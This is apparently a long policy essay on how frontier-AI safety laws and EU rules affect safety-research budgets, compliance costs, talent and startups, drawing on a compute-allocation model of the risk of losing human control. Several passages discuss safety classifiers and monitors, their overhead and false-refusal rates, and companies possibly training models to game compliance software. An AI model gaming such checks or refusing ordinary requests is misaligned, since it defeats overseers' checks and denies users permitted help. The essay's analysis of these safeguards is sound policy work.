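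Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, studied 518 patients admitted to one hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia. They compared the first half of 2003, before the guideline came out, with the first half of 2005. The share of patients who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8 to 65.8 percent, but the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 75.9 to 58.9 percent. By these percentages, about 48 patients in the earlier group turned out not to have pneumonia, and about 131 in the later one. Average antibiotic use per patient also rose, and deaths did not differ significantly.

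O'Reilly (2008) reports a similar result from a second study at a single hospital, where physicians were 39 percent more likely to misdiagnose patients with pneumonia under the four-hour measure.

National data look different. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10 percent of visits before public reporting began and 11 percent after. They gave antibiotics in 34 percent before and 35 percent after. Neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals with better scores mainly had shorter waits for all patients.

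Both sets of findings could be right. The national study included everyone who came in with respiratory symptoms, while Kanwar and colleagues looked only at patients already admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis. The national researchers couldn't check whether diagnoses were correct, and they didn't know which hospitals had financial incentives tied to their scores. Kanwar and colleagues compared two years at one hospital, so their results may reflect changes unrelated to the rule. The four-hour measure probably did harm in some hospitals, but there is little sign that it caused widespread overdiagnosis.

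The organizations responsible for the measure moved the limit to six hours anyway and excluded cases with an uncertain diagnosis, and the Infectious Diseases Society dropped the fixed time limit from its own guideline. *Joint Commission retires 4 out of 6 measures* records the end of the six-hour version, which applied to patients discharged up to December 31, 2011. Hospitals reported some version of the measure for about eight years before it was removed, even though doctors complained loudly and researchers could check thousands of patient records.

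Wachter and colleagues (2008), in *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia*, drew five lessons from the episode, two of which are especially useful for AI rules. They warn against applying results from patients with a known diagnosis to patients who don't have one yet. A doctor who knows that a patient has pneumonia has little reason to delay antibiotics, but a doctor facing an undiagnosed cough may need more time to find out what is wrong. They also recommend building a way to reassess each measure into the reporting program.

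The 72-hour deadline for incident reports in New York and Illinois could create similar pressure. The people on duty may have only a strange log entry to go on, and they could rush to classify the event or stop investigating to write the report. A false alarm would do less harm than in medicine, since a mistaken report wastes time but doesn't give anyone an unnecessary drug. A law could also reduce the pressure by accepting a short provisional report that the developer corrects later. But AI developers will have far fewer cases to learn from than medicine does, so if a deadline made their reports less accurate, it might take many years for anyone to notice.

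### Whether AI can do the paperwork

If specialists are scarce and AI agents are plentiful, the obvious answer is to have agents do the compliance work. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas make this case in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. They expect future agents to track changes in the law, turn legal requirements into internal procedures, train employees and correspond with regulators. They also expect agents to take over more technical tasks, such as searching models for weaknesses, handling much of cybersecurity and helping to work out how models reach decisions.

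The Hopkins study offers some support, since electronic measures took far fewer hours than those staff compiled from charts and claims. Technology has also made rules cheaper than expected in the past. O'Keefe and Frazier cite the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, whose compliance costs came in well below the original estimates, largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

Some tasks are hard to automate. An AI agent can't guard a data center, and it can't satisfy a rule that requires people to try to provoke a model into misbehaving. In the podcast interview *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), however, O'Keefe suggests that AI might help developers make better use of mandatory waiting periods, so that three months might bring the safety benefit that used to take six.

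The tasks that are easiest to automate, such as filing reports, often don't need scarce specialists. Safety researchers are needed to decide whether a test measures the right thing, whether a surprising result is real, and whether the evidence justifies a release. AI agents may learn to do this well too, but if a developer uses a model to judge whether that model or a closely related one is safe, someone has to know when to distrust the answer. Automation could cut total compliance hours by 80 percent and still leave specialists with most of their compliance work.

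Automating paperwork could also lead to more of it. Frazier says in the interview that if compliance cost little or nothing, there would be no reason not to extend rules to every company. However, somebody still has to read what the agents produce. An agent can write a hundred incident summaries overnight, but a person may need days to check them. The effort of writing a report currently puts some limit on how many reports a regulator can reasonably demand. Without that limit, the dead-end reports that Raheemy and colleagues found on building sites could multiply. Regulators could use AI to read the reports, as O'Keefe and Frazier propose, but a system in which one agent writes for another might give people false confidence without making any model safer.

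Alan Rozenshtein, who conducted the interview, raises a related worry based on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A company might train its models to satisfy the compliance software and neglect the danger the legislation was meant to address. Frazier replies that companies need a reward to game a measure, and that they get none under automated compliance because they carry on as before while software does their reporting.

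That reply doesn't fit well with the paper, which does suggest rewards. A company that properly used approved compliance software might face fewer inspections, or be legally presumed to have followed the rules. It would not get this protection if it manipulated the software or fed it misleading information. This condition is sensible, but enforcing it takes investigators who can recognize manipulation, and they would need much the same skills as the specialists whose time automation was supposed to save.

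### Waiting until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier propose automatability triggers, which delay a rule until AI can handle compliance. One of their examples is a ban on exporting certain model weights without authorization. The ban would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and could substantially help someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. Developers currently rely on human experts to test for this ability, which is expensive.

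In their sample text, the ban would begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of harmless models and miss no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones. It would also have to be available to every affected company for at most $10,000 per model and produce a summary that a person could easily review. The numbers are placeholders that illustrate how such a trigger would work.

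The limit on missed models would be very hard to verify. Even if a test caught every dangerous model, officials would have to try it on about 300 of them to be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 1 percent. There may not be 300 such models, and it would be reckless to build them just to check the test. Officials could use safer stand-ins, such as models trained to have a harmless skill that is similarly hard to detect, but they would have to argue that the results carry over. A strict trigger might therefore never be met, while loosening it might lead officials to approve a test that doesn't work.

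The paper argues that a trigger would encourage companies to build compliance tools, because they could expect a market for them. But AI developers, who are among the companies best placed to build such software, could have an incentive not to, since under a trigger that would postpone their own regulation. The paper's other proposals, which include subsidized computing power and advance commitments to buy the software, would help by giving outsiders a reason to build it.

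A trigger based on price also doesn't directly protect specialists' time, since a test that costs $10,000 to run might take an expert a month to interpret. If the purpose is to avoid displacing safety research, the law should limit the expert hours that compliance takes, for example to 40 per release, and require that they be measured in a trial with several developers. It could also set a final date on which the rule takes effect whether or not the software is ready. Developers would then have a reason to finish the software in time, because otherwise their own specialists would have to do the work by hand.

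## What requirements take from safety-research budgets

Money and computing power are easier to move around than expert hours. A developer can free up resources for a new safety procedure by postponing a product or serving fewer customers, and its safety research then continues as before. A requirement displaces safety research only if the company funds it from a safety budget that doesn't grow to cover the cost.

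Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research, and a new requirement costs $8 million. If the budget is fixed, $92 million is left for research. If the developer adds $8 million, the requirement displaces no research, and if it adds $5 million, the requirement displaces $3 million worth. Research funding could even rise if the requirement leads to the developer's first frank risk report and the board responds by adding $20 million.

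It's hard to tell which of these has happened, because budgets in this industry grow quickly anyway. Suppose the safety budget rises from $100 million to $150 million in the year the rule takes effect. The extra $50 million would more than cover the $8 million, but the company may already have planned to spend all of it on research. To tell, outsiders would need to know how much the budget would have grown without the rule, and they rarely see the earlier plan.

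Developers themselves may not know how much safety research a new rule displaces. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) draws on Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company describes its computing power as a single pool that it plans as a whole. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety, but it based that figure on best-effort labels for one week of 2026. With records this limited, the company would struggle to measure any such displacement.

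New money also doesn't help much if the same people have to both do the research and meet the requirements. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that safety-minded staff often do much of the work such a policy creates, and that this can divert them from what should be their top priorities.

### Minimum shares for safety

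Some people want to protect safety research by guaranteeing it a share of a developer's resources. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research.

A minimum share for safety spending protects research from compliance costs only if those costs don't count toward the minimum. Suppose a law requires 10 percent of a $1 billion development budget to go to safety, and the developer spends exactly that on research. If the $8 million procedure counts as safety spending, the company can cut $8 million of research and still meet the minimum. If it doesn't count, the company has to find the money outside its safety research. A company with the same budget that already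 spends 15 percent on safety research could cut $50 million of it without breaking the law.

A minimum share for safety research is itself an unproven practice. It measures what a company spends rather than what it learns, so a company could meet it by relabeling other work as safety research. Outsiders can count chips, and cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, which aims to make models more powerful, and Gan notes that some legitimate safety research also advances capabilities.

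In 2023 OpenAI made a voluntary pledge of this kind, promising 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible for that work in May 2024. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, the promised amount was fixed, so it would have become a smaller share of the company's computing power as the total grew. If a company's computing power doubles annually, 20 percent of its 2023 stock is 1.25 percent of its stock four years later.

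The largest companies have since made other promises. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord doesn't reserve computing power for safety research or specify which other use it should be taken from.

### A model of where the computing power comes from

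Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of how requirements affect safety-research budgets. It assumes a single developer that starts out using 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the developer's total computing power doubles every six months. Extra computing power has diminishing returns in capability research, so halving the share used for that research slows progress at any given moment by about 30 percent and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months.

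Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces all later danger. The hazard is the chance per month of permanently losing human control over AI, if that hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × exp(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly danger from having a model at the current capability level, *k* is the danger from each further step in capability, and *v* is the speed of progress. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. If progress slows, the developer takes the same steps but spends more months at each level, which adds danger. The delay also reduces danger by giving safety knowledge more time to build up before the next level.

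Half of the baseline safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the developer learns by studying models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

The model's 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed is an assumption, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower this probability to 40 percent. The other judgments about risk behind the results are also assumptions. The probabilities are useful for comparing ways to divide computing power, but they are not forecasts.

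The regulator in the model tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers may lose no more than a set amount of service, which is 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period in the main comparisons. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer.

If the extra computing power for safety comes entirely from the customers' share, every capability still arrives on schedule. At the 11.5 percent limit, safety's share can then rise to 14.8 percent while the customers' share falls to 35.2 percent, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 57.7 percent.

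From that point, the regulator could take a little more for safety from either capability research or customers. Taking a percentage point from capability research cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than taking one from customers, because the resulting delay gives safety research more time. But each point taken from capability research also makes customers wait about three days longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will no longer need once the period ends.

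How much customers lose by waiting depends on how much of the computing power freed at the end of the period they can use. If they can use all of it at once, their share jumps to 95 percent, and they lose a lot by waiting. Taking computing power from customers then removes 0.084 units of hazard for each unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research. If they can't use any of it, perhaps because it sits in hardware built for training, their share stays at 45 percent, and they lose less by waiting. Taking computing power from capability research then removes more hazard per unit of service lost than taking it from customers, at 0.111 units. The two options are equal when customers would end up with 63.5 percent.

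At this budget, timing matters more than where the computing power comes from. Early in the period, customers lose less from each point of computing power they give up, and most of the danger is still ahead. The best plan Gan found using only customers' computing power puts more than a third of all computing power into safety at the start and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. It lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent for the same loss of service. Also cutting capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point. If the probability starts at 25 percent instead, the same approach lowers it to about 14 percent.

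In the model, safety research is most valuable early on, so the timing of a requirement also matters. A procedure that uses up safety computing power in the first months displaces more valuable research than the same procedure would near the end.

The 63.5 percent threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If customers can give up 34.5 percent of their service, capability research becomes the source with the smaller marginal loss, no matter how much of the freed computing power they can use. The same is true at the original budget if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the total.

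Anthropic may be in that position. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety work there should come from slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent. Gan also infers that Anthropic could have sold customers some of the computing power it keeps for research. If so, that computing power has a higher shadow price inside the company than the revenue from selling it.

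The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers, which Gan assumed rather than measured. Under one alternative assumption, taking from customers sacrifices less value than taking from capability research, even if customers can't use any of the freed computing power. Under another, taking from capability research always sacrifices less. The model also leaves out how rivals would respond to a slower developer.

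A regulator who fixes a safety share in advance doesn't know how well the research will work. Gan tested 13 possibilities and found that this ignorance makes little difference if safety research doesn't also advance capability. If it might, and customers can use all the freed computing power, the probability of catastrophe could be as much as 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator would have achieved. For a law with a minimum share, finding out whether the work counted as safety research makes models more capable could therefore be more useful than measuring how productive that work is.

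### Required work that produces no knowledge

Under every policy Gan considers, safety research keeps at least its original 5 percent. A real developer might instead meet a requirement by taking computing power from safety research, and the same equations can estimate the effect.

Suppose a requirement uses 1 percent of the developer's total computing power throughout the takeoff period, teaches nobody anything and prevents no harm directly. The figures below follow from the baseline assumptions, though Gan doesn't report them.

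| Source of the 1 percent | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 75.0% |
| Safety research | 77.4% |
| Customers | 75.0% |
| Capability research | 74.8% |

The safety value of the displaced work, *d*, is 2.4 percentage points if the computing power comes from safety research. If the power comes from customers, *d* is zero, though they lose some service. If it comes from capability research, *d* is slightly negative, because even a useless procedure slows progress and gives the remaining safety research more time. By comparison, moving 1 percent from customers into productive safety research would lower the probability to 72.8 percent.

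The probability of catastrophe would rise quickly as the requirement took more of a fixed safety budget, reaching about 94 percent if it took the entire 5 percent.

The small benefit from slowing capability research disappears if the remaining safety research is poor. Gan proves that moving computing power from capability research to safety work that teaches nothing increases the hazard, as long as simply having a model carries some risk each month. The developer spends longer at each dangerous level. When safety gets 14.8 percent of computing power, slowing capability research no longer helps in itself if safety research is about a sixth as productive as the baseline assumes.

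Many requirements don't fit this description of useless work. A monitoring system may produce little general knowledge and still stop a dangerous action in progress. The model can't represent that benefit, because it assumes safety work reduces danger only by adding to knowledge. Such a requirement would still be worthwhile if its direct effect, *r*, exceeded the 2.4 points lost from safety research.

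### A safeguard whose cost fell

An estimate of displaced work can also be wrong because it relies on a cost measured too early. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers largely to meet its own safety framework. These programs screen a model's conversations and block certain dangerous content. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that they increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

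In January 2026 Anthropic reported on a successor to its 2025 system that added about 1 percent to computation and mistakenly refused 0.05 percent of ordinary requests, or about 500 per million instead of 3,800. Much of the reduction in computation came from running a lightweight check on every exchange and a more intensive one only on suspicious exchanges. Anthropic reported a 40-fold reduction in the added computation, but that was relative to an intermediate design that used more computation than the 2025 system. The reduction from the 2025 system was about 24-fold.

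The developer in the model uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers. Running the 2025 classifiers on all of that traffic without reducing service would take 10.7 percent of its total computing power, more than twice the share it uses for safety research. The successor would take less than half of 1 percent, not counting the time researchers spent developing it. A regulator who relied on the figure for the 2025 classifiers might have rejected the safeguard because it used too much computing power, or kept assuming that it displaced far more than it did.

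One success can't show that the overhead of safeguards usually falls, since a company has less reason to publicize a safeguard whose overhead stays high. OpenAI's monitoring now has an overhead of roughly 20 percent, about the same as Anthropic's classifiers had in 2025. Nobody knows yet whether it will fall much too. Engineers can often reduce the computing power a safeguard uses, but a procedure that needs an expert's judgment may take just as long after years of use.

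The wording of a rule affects whether developers can make such savings. If a law in 2025 had required the full, expensive check on every answer, Anthropic couldn't have moved to two stages without breaking it. A law that set a maximum rate of missed cases would have allowed the change. Regulators could also repeat their cost estimates each year, which would help if a safeguard turned out to cost more than its developer had promised.

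### Talent and funding across the field

Safety commitments may also divert people and money from other work outside the companies that make them. In February 2026, commenters on Karnofsky's post about the new version of Anthropic's framework argued over how the AI safety field had spent the previous three years.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that most of the field's resources had gone into evaluations, which test what a model can do, and "if-then commitments". An if-then commitment is a promise to add protections or slow down if a model reaches a certain level of capability. He guessed that "around 60% of talent + funding" had moved to such plans and called the focus on these commitments a huge waste. He thought people should have tried to persuade governments to slow AI development directly, for example by making companies liable for harm or stopping the construction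 of data centers.

Beth Barnes, the founder and chief executive of the evaluation organization METR, replied that METR had drawn few people from technical safety work. She thought only two or three of its current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another commenter objected that about half the staff had been around the field for years, and listed 14 of them, including Barnes. She answered that most of those listed had never held a full-time technical safety job, and that METR had hired one straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate.

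Barnes also wrote that more than one of the people METR hired had an unusually low opportunity cost at the time, because personal circumstances made other jobs difficult. For contrast, she named 30 people at Anthropic who she believed had already spent years on technical safety elsewhere.

Both figures are estimates, not measurements. Habryka introduced his with "IDK", and Barnes narrowed her claim after first stating it too broadly. Sixty percent of the field would be around 660 people, based on McAleese's 2025 count of about 1,100. Nobody in the discussion listed people or grants that would support a number like that.

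Barnes counted technical safety researchers at one organization, METR, while Habryka meant money and talent of every kind across the field. Habryka considers technical safety work one of the less valuable uses of an extra person, and values people who can communicate well or build organizations more. Barnes could be right about METR's researchers even if METR hired several people whom Habryka would have wanted working on policy.

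Habryka wrote that almost half of all safety talent works at Anthropic and that most safety work there was oriented around the company's framework. Someone objected that the framework had organized much of that work but wasn't the reason for it. Habryka conceded that he had overstated the ratios and suggested that the framework was responsible for 15 to 20 percent of the work at Anthropic.

On those numbers, Anthropic's share of the shift would be at most a tenth of the field, so reaching 60 percent would require nearly everyone elsewhere to have moved. He may have meant only people outside the AI companies, since he mentioned excluding the companies in the same comment. His 60 percent would then apply to a much smaller group.

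Another reply is that evaluations were already a priority before anyone proposed if-then commitments, and that evaluations have other uses, such as informing governments and the public about how dangerous current models are. If the same people would have worked on evaluations anyway, the commitments displaced little other work.

Even an accurate count of the people who moved wouldn't show what they would have achieved otherwise. Habryka believes advocacy for slowing AI would have done more good, but according to the same reply, there had been roughly no political appetite for an immediate slowdown. If that is right, many people who chose evaluations gave up work that was unlikely to succeed.

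## Whether compliance costs keep smaller developers out

Requirements can also prevent work by keeping new companies from starting. Suppose two researchers want to leave a large developer and found a company to test a new way of overseeing AI agents, but investors turn them down because compliance would take a quarter of the first year's budget. The loss won't appear in any developer's accounts because the company was never founded.

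How often this happens depends mainly on fixed compliance cost, the part of a compliance cost that doesn't shrink with the size of the firm. A lawyer needs about as long to read a statute for a company of ten people as for a company of ten thousand. The burden on a project is

cost share = fixed cost / total investment.

A fixed cost of $1 million takes 10 percent of a $10 million project, but only 0.1 percent of a $1 billion one.

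### An estimate from 2023

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) made this calculation for AI models while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest text then under consideration. The final Act imposes different duties, so the figures don't show what developers pay today. The analysis sorted models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, a rough guide to their capability.

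| Operations used in training | Total investment | Compliance cost | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €60.7 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234.5 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,992.5 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The largest cost for the smallest of these models is €362,500 for five extra staff to evaluate it for three months. Three work on operations and law, and two are researchers who try to make the model misbehave. The Future Society priced the researchers at the highest salary it found advertised. Technical documentation and a quality management system (a company's procedures for checking its own work) cost another €360,000. An outside evaluation costs €101,162, which covers ten days of expert time, the staff who help the evaluators, and an allowance for a 10 percent chance of failing and having to repeat it.

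Larger models need longer evaluations under these assumptions. The largest needs more than five months of internal work and has a 90 percent chance of failing its first outside evaluation. Even so, compliance costs only 1.7 times as much for the largest model as for the smallest, while the investment is 33 times as large. (The 1.34 percent counts compliance as part of the total. Dividing by the €60.7 million alone gives 1.36 percent.)

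The result depends more on the assumptions about investment than on those about compliance. The Future Society assumed that every developer spends €41.4 million a year on staff, half of OpenAI's reported staff costs for 2022. That is two-thirds of the investment in the smallest model. For a startup with the same hardware but only €4 million in staff costs, compliance would cost about 3.5 percent of investment.

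The Future Society also assumed that developers buy their chips, as leading companies often did because cloud providers lacked big enough clusters. A startup that rented chips for €1 million and spent €4 million on staff would have a cost share of more than 16 percent. Renting also raises the share for the largest models. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), put the cost of a training run with 10^26 operations at about $70 million. With the same €41.4 million for staff, the total is a little over €100 million, and the cost share rises from 0.07 percent to about 1.3 percent.

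Some of the estimate's other assumptions overstate the cost of compliance. It uses San Francisco salaries, which The Future Society thought were usually two to three times as high as European ones, and it assumes that none of the developer's existing staff do the extra work. But it leaves out delay. A startup with a year of cash can't easily wait three months for an evaluation, unless the evaluators can do most of it while the model is still in training.

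The Future Society used its results to argue for stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer a low cost estimate. But it published its calculations, so readers can replace any assumption they doubt. Duties like these could keep out a company with €5 million, though rarely one that can invest hundreds of millions.

### Who the laws cover

The three state laws leave out nearly all small companies. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a company that trains such a model. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

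These definitions appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill as amended that September, and in the bill texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* give the same revenue threshold for the signed laws in California and Illinois, respectively.

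The EU sets no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language, or that turns text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the Commission presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning it could seriously affect the whole EU market through its reach or its dangers. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power as posing a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't pose one.

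| | Operations used in training | Company revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, all frontier developers | Over 10^26 | Any | Short transparency report, incident reports |
| State laws, large frontier developers | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | Also a safety framework and risk summaries, and an audit in Illinois |
| EU, general-purpose models | Over 10^23, as a guide | Any | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
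| EU, models with systemic risk | Over 10^25, or designated | Any | Also evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

The Future Society found that compliance costs would take the largest share of the budget for models trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the state threshold. The EU normally requires documentation for such a model but not systemic-risk evaluations. About €330,000 of the €360,000 in the 2023 estimate was for a quality management system, which the European Commission doesn't list among the duties for ordinary general-purpose models. The remaining €30,000 for documentation would be 0.6 percent of a €5 million budget. A developer would also have to pay for a copyright policy and a training-data summary, whose costs The Future Society didn't estimate separately.

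Few small companies are above the state threshold of 10^26 training operations. In mid-2025, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model that exceeded it. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to train models that large. If the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year, a training run that cost $70 million in mid-2024 will cost about $24 million in mid-2027. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend any changes to the legislature.

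New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered. Frontier developers with less revenue don't have to register, so the lists won't show how many of them there are. These smaller developers must also report incidents, but they face weaker penalties, because the clauses that set fines in both states' texts name only large frontier developers. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

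Registration fees could weigh more heavily on the smaller of the large developers. New York and Illinois charge each large developer a pro rata share of the cost of running the system, but neither text specifies the basis for the shares. If ten companies split $5 million equally, each would pay $500,000, which is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.001 percent for one with $50 billion. Setting shares in proportion to revenue would remove this difference.

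### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems affect many more small companies, because they depend on what a system does, such as sorting job applications, rather than how much computing power went into it. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes the trade group's complaint that these duties were disproportionate for small companies.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed rules that were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late, which risked raising costs too much to justify the original date. The regulation also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management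 system, an option previously limited to the very smallest. It left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

The postponement took effect less than a week before the deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent the money, and the rest got more than another year. A legislature that postpones a rule this late teaches companies to put off preparing for the next one.

### How rules reach exempt companies

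The state laws normally don't cover a company that builds on somebody else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists using, licensing, hosting and building applications on others' models as activities that don't make a company a frontier developer in New York. Such a company may still face similar demands in its contracts. A startup whose eight customers each send a different safety questionnaire could spend more hours answering them than a frontier developer spends on a short transparency report.

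Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, rarely brings a company under the laws. New York counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. A startup that uses 10^23 operations to adapt a model that originally took 2 × 10^26 therefore doesn't take on the original developer's duties there. In the EU, the startup would become responsible as a provider only if its own training used more than a third of the original amount, or nearly 7 × 10^25 operations. Even then, it would have to document only its changes and the new training data.

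The EU also exempts developers that release a model's weights under a free and open license from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for businesses that use the model. To qualify, they can't charge for the model and must publish enough about how it works. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and they lose the exemption if the model poses a systemic risk.

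Small companies could lose more from a large developer's decision to keep its weights private than from any duty of their own. If a new requirement makes an open release too expensive for the large developer, startups that planned to build on the model must pay for access or use a weaker one, even if they have no compliance work themselves. Policymakers have to weigh that loss against the danger of the release, since nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them. If the model would have helped someone build a weapon, preventing its release may be the requirement's greatest benefit.

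Rules for large developers can also save small companies money. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on a model information about its capabilities, limits and training data. A startup that would have spent two weeks testing the model to learn this gets it from the developer instead. An estimate of what the rule costs small companies should subtract the value of those two weeks.

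### Evidence from other regulation

The oldest of the state laws has applied for less than a year, too short a time to measure its effect on new companies. Researchers have had longer to study Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018.

The estimate that a third of apps left the Google Play store comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which used data on 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019. The paper also found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after GDPR took effect. It estimated the long-run loss to consumers with an economic model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them.

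The fall in new apps is probably the more serious finding. Many of the apps that left may have had hardly any users, but developers can't tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of launches removes some future successes. The evidence depends heavily on timing, because the law applied to so many apps that few unaffected ones remained for comparison. The study also didn't put a value on the privacy people gained.

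In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture investment in EU and US technology startups before and after the law took effect. In the 2018 version of the paper, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent.

Those results cover only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law. The comparison could also overstate the damage. If an investor moved $1 million from a European startup to an American one, the gap between Europe and the United States would widen by $2 million, even though Europe would lose only $1 million.

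Both studies are about a law that applied to one-person app developers as well as to Google. They give good reason to worry about AI rules without size thresholds, but are weaker evidence against the state laws, which exempt almost every startup.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) covers American regulation in general. It combines data on the jobs at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of the tasks in each job, and estimates that regulatory work accounted for an average of 1.34 percent of the wage bill. The Future Society arrived at the same number by coincidence, but as a share of investment.

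The share of the wage bill spent on compliance rose with workplace size, peaked at around 500 employees and then fell. If only fixed costs mattered, the smallest workplaces would have spent the largest share. The likely explanation is that many rules exempt small firms, or that inspectors seldom visit them, while the biggest firms spread the cost over many employees. Mid-sized firms have to follow most of the rules but have fewer employees over whom to spread the cost. The study could not include companies that never opened, because they have no wage bill to measure.

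The AI developers in the middle are those that have just passed $500 million in revenue. If the full state duties cost $8 million a year, that would equal 1.6 percent of such a company's revenue, compared with 0.016 percent for a company with $50 billion in revenue. European legislators seem to have noticed a similar problem, since the European Union regulation extends some of the relief for small and medium-sized companies to those that have just outgrown the category and face similar administrative burdens.

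### The regulatory-capture argument

Some critics suspect that large developers support safety rules because the rules burden their rivals. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, partly because it can keep new competitors out. Economists call this regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and blamed the company for state rules that he thought were hurting startups.

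A law that exempts startups can't do much to keep them out. SB 53's history also fits the accusation poorly. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to the opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

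Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million spared the developers in between, which are the most likely to become serious competitors. If the largest companies had designed the bill to hold back growing rivals, they would have wanted to keep the threshold at $100 million. The other two changes helped the largest companies as well, so they look more like ordinary lobbying for weaker rules than an attempt to keep others out.

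New York's law changed in a similar way. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

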